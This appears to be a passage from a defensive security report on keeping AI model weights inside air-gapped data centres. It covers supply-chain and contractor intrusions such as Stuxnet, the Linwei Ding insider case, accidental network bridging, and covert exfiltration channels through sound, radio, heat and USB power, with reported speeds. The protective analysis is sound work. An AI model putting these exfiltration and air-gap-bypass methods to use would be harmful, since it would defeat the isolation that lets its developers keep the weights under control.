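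Free software packages carry a similar risk and are less centrally controlled. RAND describes an attack on a pre-release version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, in which attackers replaced one component with a malicious one that stole sensitive data from the computers that installed it. In 2018, malicious code in another popular package went unnoticed for nearly two months and was downloaded eight million times. A site that waited a few months before importing new software would have avoided that package, but the delay would also leave known flaws unfixed for far longer than RAND's seven-day limit.

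Suppliers may also have their own access to a site's network. The attackers who stole 110 million customers' details from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network. An air gap blocks this route if it applies to contractors too. If the company that maintains the chillers has a remote connection to them, and the chillers share a network with the computers, the site is connected to the contractor's office.

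Access stolen from a supplier can also help an attacker find people to recruit. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to access tens of millions of records from security-clearance forms at the US Office of Personnel Management. Applicants list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts on these forms, the kind of information a recruiter would want.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

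The best-known sabotage of an isolated site took place at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed. In the late 2000s, the plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, but a malicious program called Stuxnet reached them and interfered with the centrifuges.

The technical findings about Stuxnet are solid because researchers have copies of the program. A Belarusian security company discovered it in 2010, and Symantec and others analyzed it. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers through USB drives and local networks, using four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Its makers had signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted those parts as genuine. On most computers it did little except spread. If it found the software that engineers use to program certain Siemens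 industrial controllers, it looked for a particular arrangement of equipment. When it found that arrangement, it altered how the equipment ran and hid the changes from the engineers.

Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it infected. Symantec used the logs in the copies it collected to trace those infections to five organisations in Iran. Kaspersky later identified these as industrial companies, some of which supplied or installed control systems. One company was infected less than a day after Stuxnet's makers produced that copy of the program, so Kaspersky doubted that it had arrived on a USB drive.

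Contractors' staff probably then unknowingly carried the program into Natanz on a laptop or drive. The logs do not record that last step, but the inference is well supported. The damage is also inferred. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, used international inspectors' counts to estimate that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran admitted only to problems with a limited number.

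The evidence for a courier is much weaker. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into Natanz, where he allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. Yahoo's unnamed sources described him as an Iranian recruited by Dutch intelligence. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead identified a Dutch engineer and reported that the malware may have come in with a water pump. Some specialists found the pump explanation implausible. No government has publicly confirmed either account.

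The accounts of the courier and the contractors could both be true. The courier reportedly visited the site in 2007, while the infections that Symantec traced began in 2009. Symantec also found an older version of Stuxnet that was circulating by 2007. The attackers may have used the courier first and turned to the contractors later, perhaps because he could no longer get in.

Whoever made Stuxnet had to know in detail how the plant's equipment was arranged and write a program that could work there without instructions, but the program did not have to send anything large back. A thief after model weights would face a harder task, because the weights are large and must be brought out. A contractor's laptop could help both to get a program in and to carry the weights out, since it enters and leaves with its owner and its disk may have a terabyte free.

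### Applying this to an AI data centre

The imaginary training site described earlier has all the openings that Stuxnet's makers used, and some of its own. The most valuable items delivered there are its accelerators, the specialised processors that train AI models. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that nobody usually audits the firmware on graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator, although audits are normal for much other firmware. RAND found that researchers kept reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate. One flaw, disclosed in January 2024, let a malicious program read data that another program had left in a GPU's memory, potentially including model weights. To use it, an attacker would first need to get a program onto the same machine.

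The software for training models makes it easier to get malicious code into an isolated site, because it draws on many outside packages, which draw on others in turn. Some of it comes with a warning in its documentation that it is not meant for secure environments. RAND describes attacks through flaws in Ray, a system that many leading AI companies use to spread work over many computers. The attackers got at models and sensitive data, and stole computing power to mine cryptocurrency. An air gap would keep such attackers from reaching the flaws over the internet, but a malicious package inside the site could still use them to move from one machine to the next.

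Power and cooling systems run on industrial controllers, the same general class of equipment that Stuxnet attacked. If the controllers are on a separate network with no cable to the machine hall, an attacker who takes them over can stop training or damage hardware but gets no closer to the weights. If the two networks are connected, the attacker can use a chiller's controller to get into the machine hall's network. National-security experts told RAND that such low-tech infrastructure is full of weaknesses.

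The technicians who maintain the site's equipment may work for the chip maker, the cooling company or a staffing agency, each with its own standards for hiring and supervision. Technicians also take broken parts away. RAND lists several companies that threw out disks without properly destroying the data on them. At a training site, a discarded disk may hold part of the weights or an earlier version of them saved during training. Someone who collects these disks does not have to smuggle terabytes past the guards, because the site itself sends the disks out. The site should therefore destroy any unencrypted disk before it leaves.

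In 2024, RAND found few real attacks on AI infrastructure to study, which it attributed to the field being new. It warned companies not to take the small number of attacks as a sign of safety, because new infrastructure is likely to be less secure than older kinds.

### Linwei Ding and the leaks at AI companies

The best-documented insider case at an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

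The files described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its AI models. They covered:

- Google's own accelerator chips, called TPUs, and the systems built around them
- its GPU systems
- the software through which the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer
- a custom networking component called SmartNIC

Model weights are not on this list. Ding moved the files from Google's network to an online account, so he did not have to cross an air gap. Reports differ on how much he took because the charges grew. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports more than 500 files initially and more than 1,000 in a later indictment, with more than 2,000 pages in evidence.

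In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

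AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges against Ding, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the company Ding had founded in China, and on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

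Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If the earlier description is right, it is worrying that the uploads could go on for almost a year.

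An air gap would have stopped Ding from uploading anything stored behind it. But engineers consult designs and technical documents like these every day, so a company that isolated its weights might well leave such files on the office network.

Weights have leaked too, in the Meta and Mistral cases mentioned earlier. Meta's model appeared on a public forum in 2023, about a week after the company began giving copies to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so an air gap at headquarters could not protect those copies.

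### Warning signs

Several of Ding's alleged actions left traces that an employer could look for. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his involvement with two Chinese companies, one of which had offered him the post of chief technology officer. They also said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. A badge that opens doors in California while its owner's travel or logins point to another country should raise an alarm, as should a long series of uploads to a private account or a large download shortly before a resignation. Any one of these may have an innocent explanation, but the pattern is clearer if somebody compares door records, network logs and staff declarations of outside work, which are often kept by different departments.

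Colleagues may notice a compromised employee before any system does. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there is a lot of evidence that some of the people around such an employee usually suspect something, so detection depends heavily on whether they report it. They are more likely to report it if that leads to a discreet conversation than if it ends a career.

Opinions are a poor warning sign. Montes criticised the policies she later undermined, but so did many Americans who never spied. An AI company that treated doubts about its direction as a security matter would investigate mostly honest people and teach other staff to keep quiet, which would make real recruitment harder to spot.

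RAND warns that an advanced attacker may disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to restore it, will connect equipment to a system that is supposed to stay isolated. Staff need to know beforehand who can approve such a connection during an outage, because the person asking for it may sincerely be trying to restore the service.

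## How do isolated networks become connected by accident?

A network can lose its air gap without an attacker doing anything. An engineer plugs in a cable to fix a fault, or the purchasing department orders a printer with built-in wireless, and the network is connected to the outside until somebody notices. An attacker who finds such a link can use the ordinary hacking methods that the air gap was meant to prevent.

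### Small changes that bridge the gap

Suppose a storage machine at the imaginary training site keeps failing, and the manufacturer's support engineer asks to look at it. A technician connects a laptop to the machine and puts the laptop online through a phone. After the engineer finds the fault, the technician has to remember to disconnect the laptop, but nothing prompts him to, because the machine works and the link causes no symptoms. If he suspects the fault will come back, he even has a reason to leave the link in place. The site could reduce this risk by keeping the work order open until a second person has checked that the laptop is gone.

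People who need both networks can also link them. A researcher with one computer for the isolated network and another for email may be tempted to connect a single computer to both. Anyone who takes over that computer from the internet can then reach the isolated network, though a wiring diagram may still show the networks as separate because no cable runs directly between them. A laptop cabled to the isolated network can create the same link by automatically joining the office Wi-Fi.

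Many computers and printers come with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth built in. An administrator can switch the radio off, but a reset or an update may switch it on again. RAND therefore recommends changing the hardware. At SL4, the company takes every feasible step to remove unneeded parts that could be used for communication from the protected machines, including Wi-Fi modules, antennas, cameras and speakers, and removes the USB ports or fills them with epoxy. At SL5, it may not rely on settings or software to keep any of these parts off.

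The buyer first has to know that the part is there. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that computer systems have millions of physical and conceptual components, and that no one at an organisation has heard of around 98% of those embedded in its infrastructure. The percentage is plainly a rough guess, but a buyer could easily overlook a part such as a mobile modem that a cooling unit uses to report faults to its manufacturer.

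The customer may even be paying for the modem as part of a remote maintenance contract, which lets the manufacturer diagnose faults without sending anyone. The facilities department may sign this contract without asking the network security team, which then doesn't learn of the link because the facilities department sees no danger in it.

As with the chillers in the previous section, such a modem endangers the weights only if the cooling equipment shares a network with the computers. Connecting them makes cooling more efficient because the equipment can respond to the temperature of the processors, and a cable that carries those readings may be enough to join the two networks. Separate thermometers wired only to the cooling system would avoid this connection.

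### Why isolation gives way during an outage

Staff are most likely to relax isolation when something important has stopped working. They can see the harm the outage does every hour, but the harm from a temporary connection is uncertain and may never be discovered. The person who understands the fault may work for a supplier in another city, and the fix may be available only online. The person who would normally refuse the connection may be asleep, or under pressure from managers who want the service back.

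The organisation may also have built a way to bypass its own approvals, such as the "break glass" access described earlier. RAND notes that organisations often neglect the security of such routes, and an attacker may cause an outage to get staff to take shortcuts.

At SL5, RAND puts security above availability. Staff must follow the security policies even if the system is down, and they may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to debug a critical production fault. Because the company has decided this beforehand, nobody has to weigh an immediate loss against an unlikely theft during an emergency. Encryption keys are treated just as strictly, with no recovery system, so if the company loses a key, it can't recover the data.

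RAND calls for complete isolation but also lets a company approve outside connections to the isolated network for uses critical to production. The two rules are compatible if the company reviews such connections in advance and never adds one as an emergency repair.

The same priority would be hard to defend in a hospital or a power station, where a long outage can kill people. A stopped training run mainly wastes money and time, and the company can usually resume from the last saved version, but it cannot get stolen weights back. The argument is weaker for a model that customers depend on every day. Among the measures in SL4 and SL5, the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about those that significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture, as this rule clearly does. A company that adopts it needs spare parts, offline manuals and people on site who can make repairs without outside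 help. Without them, outages will be long and the pressure to break the rule will grow.

### What inspections have found

Organisations are often wrong about how isolated their networks are. Seán McGurk, who directed a national cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, submitted a statement for a congressional subcommittee hearing on cyber threats on 25 May 2011 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, quotes him as telling the hearing that in hundreds of assessments of private organisations, his team had never found the network that ran industrial equipment separated from the company's business network. He said the two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

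McGurk repeated the point after leaving government for the security company Centripetal Networks. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, quotes him as saying that he had conducted over 500 assessments of critical infrastructure around the world, was told every time that there was no connectivity, and never found that to be true. He again put the average at about 11 connections.

Both accounts come from the same man, so the second does not independently confirm the first. By the time of the second, he worked in an industry that sells protection against such connections. The connections he counted led to business networks, which usually have internet access, so an attacker would need at least one more step to reach the equipment. Some of these connections were probably deliberate, for instance to send production figures to head office. The organisations he assessed may not have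 been typical, and the 2011 figures may no longer hold. Still, he found no separated network in hundreds of assessments.

*SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale* argues that the main problem is the false sense of security companies get from believing their networks are air-gapped. A company that is sure nobody can reach its machines has less reason to update them or watch for intruders, so an unnoticed connection may do more damage there than on a network whose owner expects attacks.

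Configuration mistakes expose many systems that rely on software to keep outsiders away. RAND reports that in more than 11% of over 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, an organisation disclosed information unintentionally. In 2017, attackers broke into nearly 23,000 databases that a common configuration mistake had left without a password, and held the data to ransom. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, similarly left the control panels for groups of servers open to the internet. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments, which it had believed to be closed, had live internet access.

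These cases show that a company can be wrong about its own systems for some time, which is a good reason to test an air gap regularly. None of them shows a true air gap failing.

### Automated tests and the 300 events

At SL4, RAND asks companies to test the isolation of their weights continually. Staff place a program inside the protected setup that tries to copy itself and to contact a point on the internet. If the network is properly isolated, every contact attempt fails. If a message gets through, the security team can trace the machine that sent it and close the route. Some practitioners call this blue-dye testing, after the dye plumbers add to water to find a leak.

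The NSA caught the agent.btz malware when it tried to contact the outside. A network's owner can run a test program that makes similar attempts, and so find a link without waiting for real malware to try it.

Many Secret and Top Secret networks run such tests, according to RAND. One expert told RAND that these networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. It is unclear from the published account whether that figure applies to each network, which would mean an event almost every day, or is the total for many networks, in which case a given network might go years without one.

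It also does not break the events down by cause or duration, and it offers no evidence that anyone took data during them. A test message that got out once and a cable that stayed in place for a month might each count as one event. Because the figure comes from a single unnamed source, it cannot support an estimate of how often an AI company's air gap would fail. It does suggest that accidental links occur even on networks with strict rules and vetted staff, so a company new to this kind of isolation should expect some too.

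RAND warns that a capable attacker could exploit such events. The attacker would have to notice the link from outside while it was open, or already have malware inside waiting for one. A few minutes might be enough to send out a password or an encryption key, but a very large file would take much longer. The security team therefore needs to close the link and find out how long it was open and what crossed it.

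A test that finds nothing does not prove that the network is isolated. It can miss a link that was open for only an hour between two attempts, or one on a cooling controller that cannot run the test program. If the program only tries to reach the internet, it may also miss a connection to the office network, because a firewall there might block the message. The company can check for that by having the program also try to reach a computer on the office network.

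Other checks cover some of these gaps. At SL4, RAND wants people to attempt exfiltration by hand, starting from the machine that stores the weights and looking for unexpected ways out. At SL3 and above, the company frequently compares the software that protects the weights with a secured reference copy (a gold image). RAND wants any differences corrected, even innocent mistakes, so that security does not gradually decline. Staff also search the premises for unauthorised devices, about once a month at SL3. At SL5, they inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week, looking for signs such as drill holes and replaced cables.

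All of this depends on knowing what is on the network. After the agent.btz outbreak, the US military could not say how many computers it had, and an organisation in that position is unlikely to know which of its computers have a second connection.

### Copies left outside the isolated network

Even a perfectly isolated network does not protect the weights if another copy exists elsewhere. Training software periodically saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Engineers also make backups, and a researcher may copy a model to another server for a test and forget to delete it. RAND is concerned about both copies the security team never knew about and copies everyone has forgotten.

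A checkpoint from early in training may be of little use to a thief, but one from the last few days may be almost as good as the finished model. Some test copies are also much smaller than the original, because engineers can store each weight less precisely, in only four bits. RAND notes that such versions still perform decently. A search only for files of the original size would miss them.

Organisations outside AI have often lost data through secondary copies. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure environment. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street containing details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

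A single mistake can also expose a very large amount of data. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token allowed more access than intended. That is 38 times the size of a one-terabyte set of model weights. RAND does not say that anyone stole the Microsoft data.

To prevent stray copies, RAND asks companies at SL2 either to block unauthorised copying of the weights or to search the network regularly for unauthorised copies. At SL3, at most 20 people may have the ability to copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The tamper-resistant hardware that RAND accepts at SL5 would prevent forgotten copies on other servers, because it cannot output the weights. RAND also thinks this hardware would be less vulnerable to configuration errors.

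A company that moves an existing model behind an air gap also has to search its old systems for copies. Checkpoints, backups and test copies from development may still be on the connected network, and isolating the latest version doesn't protect them.

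## Can data leave an isolated computer by radio, light, sound or heat?

A working computer gives off radio waves, light, sound and heat, and disconnecting its network cable stops none of them. Someone nearby with suitable equipment can sometimes recover information from these emissions.

A side channel is information that equipment leaks in normal operation. For example, a cipher machine may click differently at different settings, and a microphone on the other side of a wall may be enough to reveal them. In a covert channel, malicious software already on the computer deliberately signals to a receiver elsewhere by making some part of the machine flicker, hum or warm up in a pattern.

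Keeping malware out of an isolated network prevents covert channels but not side channels. A spy using a side channel, however, gets only what the equipment happens to leak, while malware can send a specific file.

### TEMPEST and the long history of listening in

Governments worried about side channels long before most people had a computer. RAND dates American awareness of the problem to the Second World War. Decades of work followed on exploiting other countries' stray emissions and suppressing one's own. The government name for this field, TEMPEST, covers both the spying and the standards that guard against it. The first unclassified paper on the subject appeared only in 1985.

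According to RAND, the CIA studied the emissions from an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. A 1988 US Navy security manual warned that foreign governments were continually attacking American facilities to exploit such emissions. RAND also cites a book describing cases in industrial espionage, so companies have been targets too.

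The necessary equipment has become cheaper. In one experiment that RAND describes, researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room by picking up electrical emissions. In 2023, Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad showed that, in at least some circumstances, a phone's microphone can reveal a password with high probability from the sound of someone typing it. An attacker could use the typist's own phone by infecting it. Both experiments targeted short pieces of data that a computer or its user handles repeatedly, which gives a listener many chances to capture them correctly.

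### What a covert channel needs

A covert channel works only if the attacker has code running on the isolated computer, a receiver within range of the signal, and enough time to send the data before anyone notices. The attacker can get the code in through a USB drive, a supplier or an insider, as described earlier.

The receiver is difficult to arrange because it has to pick up the signal and then get the data out of the building. A phone can do both. *COVID-bit* (2022), a paper on radio emissions, labels its example of an attack using a phone "insider". The phone's owner could be an accomplice or an honest employee whose phone is infected. An accomplice who can reach the machine might prefer to copy the data onto a drive, so a covert channel is most useful at a site that blocks USB ports but allows phones.

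Time matters because these channels are slow and some of them disturb the computer in ways that a user can see. Most also only carry data out. *BitWhisper* (2015) notes that an attacker cannot use the sound, light and radio channels it reviews to send anything into the isolated network. The attacker therefore cannot ask the malware to resend a lost part of a message or to look for a different file.

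A few methods send signals into an isolated network. *VisiSploit* (2016) describes an experiment in which Shamir and colleagues signalled to malware inside such a network by shining a blinking laser at an ordinary office printer with a scanner. Blinds would block the laser. *Fansmitter* (2016) mentions another group's proposal to send commands through the electricity supply.

### The laboratory work, medium by medium

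Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, wrote or co-wrote much of the research on these channels. A typical paper shows that software alone can make a component found in most computers send signals.

Researchers have studied radio the most. Any wire emits radio waves when the current in it changes quickly, and software can influence when that happens. Kuhn and Anderson described an early method, "soft tempest", that used a video card. AirHopper, a later method by Guri and colleagues, uses the video card's emissions to reach the FM radio in a nearby phone. Researchers have since produced signals from a computer's memory connections, its USB ports in *USBee* (2016), and the cables to its disks in *SATAn* (2022). A computer can therefore still transmit by radio after its Wi-Fi card is removed. *COVID-bit* recommends in its subtitle staying at least two metres away from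 an air-gapped computer.

A processor also produces a magnetic field that changes with its workload. The MAGNETO channel uses these changes to send data to a phone's compass sensor. Metal enclosures that block radio waves are much less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields, and ODINI, which describes a related channel, reports getting data out of a computer inside such an enclosure.

The same changes in workload alter how much current the computer draws. In PowerHammer, a sensor on the electrical wiring measures those changes. Because the wiring runs outside the room, the sensor may not need to be in the room with the computer.

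Software can send data out through any light it controls, including the lights on a keyboard or a disk drive. *VisiSploit* uses a screen to display an image that a camera can detect but people cannot see. *DiskFiltration* (2016) explains that researchers have paid less attention to optical channels because people nearby can usually see the light.

Sound channels at first depended on loudspeakers, which can play notes too high for people to hear. Removing the loudspeakers is an obvious countermeasure, so researchers found other parts that make noise. *Fansmitter* uses the cooling fans, *DiskFiltration* the moving parts of a hard drive, and *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) the power supply. MOSQUITO needs no microphone because it uses a second computer's loudspeakers or headphones to pick up the sound. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver.

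Heat is the slowest medium. *BitWhisper* varies the temperature of one computer until the sensors in an adjacent computer respond. Unlike most of the other channels, this one can carry data in both directions.

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares the speeds researchers have reported for several of these channels, and *VisiSploit* gives typical distances for each medium as of 2016. The table combines the two and adds Guri's figures for the smartwatch. The countermeasures follow from what each channel needs to work.

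| Medium | Reported speed | Reported distance | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 160–640 bits per second (USBee) | About 5–10 m | Keep receivers away; shield the equipment |
| Magnetic field | Up to 5 bits per second (MAGNETO) | A phone close by | Keep phones away |
| Power line | 10 or 1,000 bits per second (PowerHammer) | Along the wiring | Filter and guard the wiring |
| Light | No figure in the comparison | Line of sight; about 1–8 m for a hidden screen image | Cover lights; keep cameras and windows out of view |
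| Sound | 10–166 bits per second (MOSQUITO); up to 20 (CASPER, an internal loudspeaker); up to 50 (SmartAttack) | About 15 m; over 6 m for SmartAttack | Remove loudspeakers; ban phones and watches |
| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour (BitWhisper) | 40 cm | Move the computers apart |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit per second (SPECTER) | A phone plugged in, a device in view, or an antenna touching the cable | Block unused ports; ban phones |

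These figures come from separate experiments under different conditions, so small differences between them mean little. They are also not an upper limit. *SATAn* cites a paper on BitJabber, a radio channel that its developers described as the world's fastest of its kind. Still, speeds like those in the table are far more practical for stealing passwords and encryption keys than terabytes of weights.

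### SmartAttack: a watch as the receiver

Employees who leave their phones at the door may not think to leave their smartwatches. In the attack that Guri described in June 2025, malware on the isolated computer plays sound too high-pitched for people to hear, and malware on the watch records it. The watch then sends the data over Wi-Fi, a mobile network or Bluetooth. The attacker has to infect both devices, and someone has to wear the watch near the computer.

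Guri reports speeds of up to 50 bits per second and distances of more than six metres, but the signal was unreliable when that speed and distance were combined. He tested a laptop's built-in speakers and two kinds of external loudspeaker at distances from one to nine metres. At 5 bits per second, the laptop's signal arrived without errors at every distance. At 50 bits per second, an eighth of the bits were wrong at six metres, and the message was lost at eight metres. The wearer's body also weakened the signal when it was between the watch and the computer.

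Oddly, the laptop's 50-bit signal arrived without errors again at nine metres. Guri suggests that echoes may have helped. The samples may also have been very small. Every error rate he reports between 0% and 100% is, allowing for rounding, a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that each came from a test message of about 24 bits, or three letters of text. The experiment is good evidence that the signal can cross a room, but weak evidence of how often it would arrive intact.

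Guri tested only one kind of background noise, someone typing on a mechanical keyboard. It hardly interfered with the signal, because most of the noise from the keys is much lower in pitch.

Guri considers several defences. Banning watches is the most direct, although people may ignore the ban and somebody has to enforce it. Ultrasound detectors would raise false alarms, since motion sensors and industrial machinery also produce ultrasound, and jamming the signal could disturb other equipment. Removing or disabling loudspeakers and microphones, which he calls "audio-gapping", leaves the computers unable to send or receive the signal. A site that meets RAND's SL4 should already have removed the loudspeakers and banned other devices near the weights.

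### SPECTER: signalling through USB power

SPECTER, which Choi and colleagues published in October 2026, leaks data through an attached USB device, without a loudspeaker. Malware on the isolated computer repeatedly changes the device's state, and someone reads the pattern from how the device behaves. The stolen data never crosses the USB connection as a file or message, so a security product that only inspects USB transfers would miss it.

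The researchers tried this in a controlled laboratory on a Windows laptop and a desktop running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They reached 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second with a phone plugged in to charge. The Android phone needed an app under the attacker's control, while the iPhone needed a person to watch the charging symbol.

The fastest result, one bit per second, came from watching the light on a mouse attached to the Windows laptop. A webcam and a USB hub also worked on the laptop, at a quarter of that speed, but a keyboard and a headset adapter did not. None of the five accessories produced a usable signal on the Ubuntu desktop. This is relevant to AI companies because their training clusters generally run Linux, but only one Ubuntu machine was tested, and both phones worked with it.

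A radio receiver could detect the switching too, but the researchers tested it only with the antenna touching the USB cable. Two example messages, of 6 and 48 bits, arrived intact. The researchers did not measure the error rate, try greater distances or vary the surroundings.

The malware also needs administrator rights, and its activity can be obvious, because the mouse stops responding whenever the malware disables it and a phone may light up each time it starts charging. Choi and colleagues suggest recording repeated changes to the state of USB devices, restricting who can make them, and keeping personal phones away from sensitive computers. They did not test these defences, and warn that malware with administrator rights might interfere with monitoring on the same machine. Physically removing or filling the USB ports, as RAND recommends at SL4, does not rely on software that the malware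 could tamper with.

### From a laboratory to a data hall

SmartAttack and SPECTER both used ordinary computers in surroundings much quieter than a hall full of accelerators. Servers usually have no loudspeakers, and most have no screen or keyboard, so several of the channels lack the hardware they need. The fans and pumps in a data hall would probably drown out the noise of one computer's fan or disk. High-pitched sound might carry better, but Guri's remark about industrial machinery suggests that a data hall has ultrasonic noise too.

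Channels that rely on workload would face noise from other machines. In an office, a single computer may cause most of the changes in the current on its circuit, but a data hall has thousands of processors that speed up and slow down as they train a model, so one machine's signal would be a small part of the total. The size of the hall does not guarantee protection, because an attacker who controlled many machines might be able to produce a stronger signal.

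Heat would be almost useless in a server room. The cooling system carries it away, and its 40-centimetre range reaches only neighbouring machines. Those are normally on the same isolated network, so sending data to them brings it no closer to the outside.

All of this is inferred from how the channels work. Measurements in a working data hall would be much better evidence, particularly for radio and power lines, where it is hard to guess whether the larger currents would strengthen the signal more than the noise would mask it.

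The transfer station is more like the laboratories. It has ordinary desktop computers, it may be fairly quiet, and staff work there all day. It may have an isolated computer and a connected one in the same room, as in Shirey's example of an air gap. *BitWhisper* and MOSQUITO were designed for such pairs. If both computers were infected, the connected one could receive the signal and send the data over the internet, without a phone or an accomplice. Putting the two computers in separate rooms would be a cheap precaution.

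### Has anyone used a covert channel in a real attack?

RAND lists the malware badBIOS and Ramsay as examples of communication across an air gap. ESET analysed Ramsay, a framework for collecting documents, but nobody has confirmed that badBIOS existed.

In 2013, Dragos Ruiu, a well-known security researcher, claimed that malware called BadBIOS passed data between infected computers by ultrasound from their loudspeakers. It also infected several operating systems and survived attempts to rewrite the computer's basic firmware, he said, according to The Register's *Indestructible, badass rootkit BadBIOS* (2013). Other specialists were split over whether to believe him.

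Ruiu gave other researchers copies of his hard drives, but no one had confirmed the problem when Dark Reading published *Research into BIOS attacks underscores their danger*. *Researcher skepticism grows over badBIOS malware claims* (l33tdawg, 2013), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that Ruiu's peers could not reproduce his findings. One of them, Arrigo Triulzi, examined the data and said he was "getting increasingly skeptical due to the lack of evidence". No proven case has emerged since.

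Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* explains that research on sound channels made the story more plausible. But that research showed only that an infected computer could send data by sound. It did not show a new way to infect one, and it could not establish what had happened to Ruiu's machines. RAND's example should therefore count as unconfirmed.

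ESET's 2021 survey found no malware that crossed an air gap by a physical signal, though it covers only malware that somebody discovered. It suggests that attackers have had little need for such methods while USB drives worked. If more sites block removable media properly, some attackers may find covert channels worth the effort.

Side channels have a stronger record of real use than covert channels, because the Egyptian case and the Navy's warning concern actual espionage. The lack of confirmed covert-channel attacks is therefore not a reason to ignore TEMPEST.

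### Accelerators and the experts' disagreement

Side channels were among the subjects that most divided RAND's experts. Opinions also varied widely on other attacks that academics seldom study or that only a few attackers use. A lack of academic study probably does not explain the disagreement about side channels, since RAND says there are thousands of papers on them. The experts may have disagreed more about which attackers use side channels and how well these channels work outside a laboratory, and little of that information is public.

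Many of those who doubted the threat thought a full set of weights was too large to leak directly through a side channel, because so little information gets out at a time. But RAND points out that a thief could use a side channel to get the key that decrypts the weights, or a credential that gives access to them. These two points don't settle how much a company should spend on this defence.

RAND considers accelerators such as GPUs more vulnerable than older kinds of processor. Their temperature, sound, power use or sharing of resources may reveal something about the weights or the keys that protect them. Researchers have shown that information can leak between GPUs in the same system and between applications running on the same GPU.

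A malicious program could use leaks inside a system to learn about data that it has no permission to read, but it would still need a way to get that data out of the building. A spy outside the building needs no program on the machine, but has to pick out one processor's emissions from those of thousands. RAND says that side-channel attacks on AI models are at an early stage and that more specialised ones may follow, as happened with attacks on encryption keys.

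RAND recommends stricter protections against more capable attackers. At SL4, it asks companies to protect stored weights against only the simplest TEMPEST attacks. At SL5, it adds measures such as artificial noise and time delays, which make it harder to infer what a machine is computing from its emissions. It also asks that the model take the same time to answer every query, so that response times reveal nothing.

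## How long would it take to move a model's weights out?

At 50 bits a second, SmartAttack's top reported speed, a thief could send out a password in about two seconds, but a large model's weights would take about 5,000 years. Both figures come from the same division:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

### The calculation for one terabyte

The size of a model's weights depends on the number of parameters (individual numbers) and the storage each one takes up. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, an online post, notes that current models can have trillions of parameters, or terabytes of data. A convenient example is a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, which takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also bases an estimate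 on a one-terabyte model. RAND reported in 2024 that some frontier models were already that large or larger.

| Rate | Example | 1 TB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits an hour | BitWhisper (heat), at its fastest | About 110 million years | 32 hours |
| 1 bit a second | SPECTER (USB power), at its fastest | About 250,000 years | About 4 minutes |
| 50 bits a second | SmartAttack (sound), at its fastest | About 5,000 years | 5 seconds |
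| 1,000 bits a second | PowerHammer (power line), at its fastest | About 250 years | Under a second |
| 1 million bits a second | A slow internet connection | 93 days | Under a second |
| 1 billion bits a second | An ordinary office network cable | 2.2 hours | Under a second |

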